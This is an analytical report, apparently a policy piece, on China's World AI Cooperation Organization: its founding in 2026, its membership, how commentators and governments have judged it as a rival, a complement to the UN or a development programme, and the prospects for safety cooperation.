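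Short lists of the organization's members can give different impressions of it. The Foreign Ministry's account of the ceremony names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) uses a selection from Reuters that includes Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Both lists are accurate, but the first suggests a group of China's neighbours, while the second suggests a group with several countries under American sanctions.

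The populations of the 37 countries add up to about 3.3 billion, or 40% of humanity, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that total. The countries also cover about 40% of the world's land. A Chinese science exchange centre, which SESEC cites, overestimated both shares at nearly half.

### Still being set up

In August 2026, SESEC reported that WAICO was still finalizing its leadership and governance. Guo's statement of 9 November suggests that much of this work remained. He said that China's ratification showed its commitment to preparing and building the organization (筹建), and that China would push for it to start operating as an actual entity (实体化运行). This wording makes it unlikely that WAICO already had a working secretariat. Guo invited more countries to join, but he did not name WAICO's head, give a date for a Council meeting or set out a programme of work.

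The delay isn't a sign of trouble. Less than five months have passed since the signing, and most of the signatories have to consult their parliaments or cabinets. But nobody can yet judge WAICO by its work. Claims that China "established" a governing body in July, as in the headline of China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), are premature, and the agreement gives WAICO no evident power to govern.

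### The pledges made around the founding

At about the same time, China made several offers of help to developing countries that were separate from WAICO. The clearest was Xi's promise, in his WAIC speech, of 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over the next five years. According to China Economic Review, China is to provide the places, so developing countries outside WAICO could presumably benefit too, and the courses need not wait for the organization to open. The promise amounts to a modest 1,000 places a year, or about eight for each of the world's roughly 130 developing countries. The period runs to 2031, so it is too early to say whether China is keeping the promise, and Guo gave no count of people trained so far.

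China's other offers included regional centres for AI cooperation and MAZU, a system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather. MAZU is the furthest along, because China's weather service had already presented it at the 2025 WAIC, a year before WAICO had any members. The centres need buildings, staff and host governments, so they will take longer to show results.

The National Development and Reform Commission's eight-area plan is also a Chinese government programme for Chinese departments to carry out. WAICO may later take over some of this work, since its first two priorities are capacity building and matching supply with demand. If it does, it will be hard to tell what WAICO has added to what China would have done anyway.

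The July 2026 report by Yao et al., a Chinese account of the year's progress, has the same difficulty with the Action Plan. Its examples include the ASEAN safety network and telecommunications standards, which are real steps but went ahead through existing channels, without WAICO.

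## Rival, complement or development programme: how WAICO has been judged

### The reception in 2025

Much of the foreign commentary on the Action Plan compared it with the American plan released three days earlier. *'Marathon at F1 speed'* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2025) reported that China was presenting itself as a clear alternative to the United States. For *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*, Hendrix (2025) interviewed Graham Webster, who edits Stanford's DigiChina project and had just returned from the conference. Webster saw a stark contrast between the plans, noting that the American one has "Winning the race" on its cover, but also some overlap. Both plans encourage open models and industrial upgrading, and both reach out to other countries, though Washington focused on like-minded allies and Beijing on the Global South.

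His doubts were about the detail, and he called a lot of the plan "vibes-based". He couldn't work out how technology could be both open and "controllable". The call for "multi-stakeholder" governance did interest him, because China has traditionally wanted governments alone to run such things. WAICO is closer to the traditional view, since SESEC mentions no place in it for companies, universities or campaign groups, even as observers.

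Safety researchers took a strong interest in the 2025 conference, though more in the access it gave them than in the plan. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) describes what appears to have been Geoffrey Hinton's first visit to China. He discussed AI safety with Shanghai's party secretary, who sits on the Politburo, and with a vice minister of science and technology. The conference also held its first plenary session on safety. It had 16 forums on AI safety and governance, up from 15 the year before.

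According to Thome, the prominent Western technologists who had attended in earlier years, including Hinton, were absent in 2026. By then the debate had moved from the plan to WAICO, which commentators interpreted in three different ways.

### A rival to Western-led bodies

In DigiChina's forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China called WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance. On her account, China designed it as a counterweight to bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, which is tied to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Developing countries can't afford the best American models and are wary of taking rules from institutions they didn't build, so China is betting that they will prefer a body in Shanghai. China can then steer members towards its own AI technology. If she is right, WAICO will give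 China influence over the rules and a large group of dependent customers.

The claim that WAICO is a counterweight has some Chinese support. A research institute whose analysis appears in China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) contrasts a Chinese path built around WAICO with an American path of export controls and exclusive groups. But the analysis is not a reliable guide to the organization. It credits WAICO with three tasks that SESEC and RCC do not list: classifying the risks of large models, running a dedicated fund and responding to cross-border AI attacks. The same page dates the American plan to July 2026, a year too late.

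A harder objection to calling WAICO an anti-Western bloc is that China invited Germany and South Korea to help design it in 2025. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, made an argument that does not depend on who was invited. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), he argued that WAICO need not replace any existing body. If it trains officials, convenes governments and sets technical standards, he wrote, it will gradually shape what counts as good practice, and its members can then argue for China's state-centred approach in more influential forums. He accepted that China's bid for leadership was so far "more aspirational than impactful".

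Caster worried most about Serbia, a European state that has given the organization early legitimacy. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) misses this point by describing all 29 founders as countries of the Global South.

There is demand for an organization like WAICO. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) counts 118 countries outside existing international AI governance initiatives. But Schaefer doubted that China could meet the demand, because its earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies had not been very successful. She thought this offer was better than most, but wanted to see a broader range of countries sign before she believed in it.

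WAICO already had 38 signatories by mid-August, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), and the Foreign Ministry's count in November was no higher. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership vastly, mostly within the Global South, which would make it larger but not much more varied.

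The weakest part of the argument is the link between joining WAICO and depending on Chinese technology. Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded nearly a billion times, according to Chatham House, and downloading them doesn't require a treaty. Open weights also make it hard to lock customers in. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, noted in the CEIAS collection that nobody can charge a lasting premium for a model that anyone can run and modify. Countries could still come to depend on the cloud services, chips and training that surround the models. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS expects Chinese norms to spread through this infrastructure more than through anything WAICO writes.

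### A complement to the UN

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Those who see it as a complement to the UN point to its founding agreement, which commits it to supporting the UN's work on AI. They add that WAICO could provide the help its members want, which the UN also wants to provide but has little money for.

The UN's work on AI began before either Chinese proposal of 2025. Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in 2023, and its final report in 2024 recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. Member states endorsed both that year in the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly created the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. According to Camelli and de Mooij, the UN Dialogue doesn't negotiate treaties and received no new money from the UN's regular budget.

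The first UN Dialogue met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, ten days before the WAICO ceremony. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN member states. Companies, scientists and civil society groups also took part. The UN Panel, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report there. The report's central warning was that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicize the evidence.

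More than 1,500 written submissions had come in over the preceding six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. WAICO's members are all governments, so one would expect it to emphasise capacity building, as it does, even if China had not planned it that way.

China deserves limited credit for the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue. The Action Plan backed both a month before the General Assembly created them, but member states had already agreed to them in principle the year before. China was a large and useful supporter of ideas that others had put forward, and there is no public evidence that the Action Plan changed the resolution or won it votes.

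Webster suggested that China has a self-interested reason for that support, since its Security Council veto makes the UN a comfortable venue. But the veto doesn't apply in the General Assembly, which created both AI bodies.

The most specific case for WAICO as a complement concerns funding. In Geneva, Guterres promoted a Global Fund for AI that would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. He also said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported training network. Graylin and colleagues note that WAICO's programme closely matches the proposed fund and that the two could be joined. But they can't be joined yet, because the fund was still only a proposal that summer and nobody has published a budget for WAICO.

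WAICO's formal tie to the UN is also weak, and Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as outside the UN system. Guterres's remark was about WAICO's Chinese origins, and he made it as a guest at China's conference.

WAICO may also outlast the UN Dialogue. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, and its current mandate covers no session after that, according to participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize. WAICO will have a permanent secretariat if its treaty enters into force. If the General Assembly lets the Dialogue lapse, WAICO could become a substitute for it rather than a complement.

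### A development offer

Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, emphasised what China is offering, though she was writing about the whole 2026 conference and not only WAICO. Most countries have no frontier lab (a company building the most advanced models) and risk being shut out of an economy that runs on AI. China's promise to protect them from that probably matters more to their leaders than to officials in Washington, who tend to dismiss such language. On this reading, WAICO is mainly a development programme, and its talk of governance is secondary.

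Even some of America's partners fear exclusion. Participants in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues said that many members of Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI and chip supply chains, wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. The US government had recently delayed the release of one, Anthropic's Fable 5. Blablová thought that Washington's fast-changing policies could make China look like the steadier partner. But China's reliability is also uncertain. Chatham House notes that Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba and other developers whether foreign users should be able to download the companies' models.

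Costigan doubted that China would treat its partners as equals. China's claim to be a developing country gets harder to believe as its economic power grows, and she expected it to put its political preferences first. Her example was Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters. Xi told the conference that AI shouldn't erode other nations' cultural uniqueness, but Costigan found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's project. Taiwan is an extreme example because China claims it as its territory. A government in Zambia or Laos might never provoke Beijing in the same way.

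Commentators have also questioned whether WAICO adds anything to the offer. Blablová described it as mostly a container for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues report called it "more of an optics exercise". They thought that China had so far built capacity abroad mainly by releasing open models. They also said, incorrectly, that WAICO had few African participants; ten of its 29 founders are African.

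### Graylin's verdict

Graylin concluded that the competitive reading is right about why China founded WAICO, which was to gain ground on the West, but that the complementary reading is right about what the organization proposes to do, which is largely what the UN also wants done.

The facts of WAICO's founding support the second half of this claim better than the first. Two of its three work priorities, capacity building and support for the UN, fit the view of WAICO as a complement. The third, matching supply with demand, has no counterpart in Guterres's fund as Graylin describes it, and is the priority most likely to benefit Chinese companies. Graylin himself reported that Chinese labs earn little at home from text models and increasingly depend on foreign customers. Part of WAICO's substance is therefore also competitive, in an ordinary commercial sense.

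China's intent is harder to establish. The headquarters in Shanghai, Xi's personal sponsorship and the lack of any major Western democracy are consistent with a plan to build a rival. Graylin reports a stronger view, that the absence of those democracies is "the point". The 2025 invitations to Germany and South Korea count against this stronger view, as does the rule that any state may join. China may have wanted as many members as possible and found that most of the willing ones were poor. The private plan to recruit mainly in the Global South suggests that China has since accepted this.

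### Where governments stand

The closest thing to an American position on WAICO is a letter that the State Department drafted in August 2026 for signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, which the United States and 34 other countries had adopted in June. According to ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, the department warned in the draft that countries joining China's framework would probably lose their place in the American coalition. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it read. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter, and a draft is weaker evidence of policy than a public statement.

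Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, replied on 19 August that China did not want to form camps on AI and that each country had the right to choose its own partners.

Kazakhstan is the awkward case for Washington. *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026) points out that it joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. According to Xinhua, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev came to Shanghai, praised China's leadership in founding WAICO and said it could become a leading international institution in AI. Apart from Xi's, his is the only endorsement by a signatory's leader in Xinhua's report of the founding. Chinese state media chose what to quote, and a guest's praise doesn't reveal what Kazakhstan expects to gain. Statements from Brazil, Indonesia or South Africa would be more informative, because those countries can more easily refuse China.

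The closest the European Union came to a statement on WAICO was about the UN. In Geneva, the European Commission's Roberto Viola called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The American representative, a White House adviser, stressed adoption and economic growth. Neither Chatham House nor the CEIAS contributors quote an official EU or Indian position on WAICO. That is weak evidence that the EU and India have been silent, but neither has signed. The EU and Germany joined the American group, Pax Silica, in June. South Korea is also a member, and China had courted both it and Germany in 2025.

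### Safety work without the United States

Any safety rules WAICO agreed on would not cover most of the world's advanced AI development. The UN Panel reported that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Webster pointed out in 2025 that an international effort led by China might discipline Chinese companies, and other countries could restrict American ones within their own borders, but neither would contain a dangerous system built in the United States. This gap is serious if the worry is loss of control, because one lab's mistake could affect everyone.

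American membership matters less for reducing the misuse of Chinese open models, which are popular in many of the countries WAICO is trying to recruit. Blablová cited studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. If WAICO pushed Chinese developers to test more rigorously, users everywhere would benefit, even if the United States did not join. But WAICO would have to publish bad results about companies whose products it is also helping to sell.

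Outsiders could help with that, which is one argument for taking part. Graylin recommended that Western countries seek observer status, join technical work on evaluation standards and connect WAICO's programmes to the proposed UN fund. He thought a boycott would leave the subject of AI capacity in the Global South entirely to China. Several people he met in Shanghai also suggested, without prompting, an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He thought an arrangement that requires little of Beijing is still worth having if it gives other countries a new way to verify what is going on.

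The first objection to sending Western observers to WAICO is that China could use their presence to claim legitimacy for the organization, whatever access the observers gained. If Chinese regulators see safety mainly as information control, Western participation could also lend respectability to censorship standards. Graylin set out this objection himself and judged it right about China's motives but wrong about the consequences. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, was more pessimistic about the motives and expected Beijing not to negotiate on AI safety in good faith at all. He was writing about talks between the US and Chinese governments, but the doubt would apply at least as strongly to an organization that China hosts.

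The US-China dialogue on AI is also an alternative to WAICO. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to set up these intergovernmental talks, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, wanted them to stay a modest exchange of technical practice on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability. The United States can discuss all of these subjects with China directly, so it has little need to join WAICO. Countries such as Britain or Japan, which have their own testing institutes but no part in the talks, would gain more from joining.

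Nobody can take the seat yet, because the Council would have to grant it and has no announced meeting date. Shared testing could start sooner and is easier to defend, because other countries can rerun a test and check the result. In July the state think tank CAICT invited organizations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and evaluation capacity at a UN telecommunications summit in Geneva. Graylin advised starting with cyber, biological and chemical misuse, where Chinese officials are more receptive than they are on loss of control. A foreign institute could run such tests on a Chinese open-weight model now, without asking WAICO.
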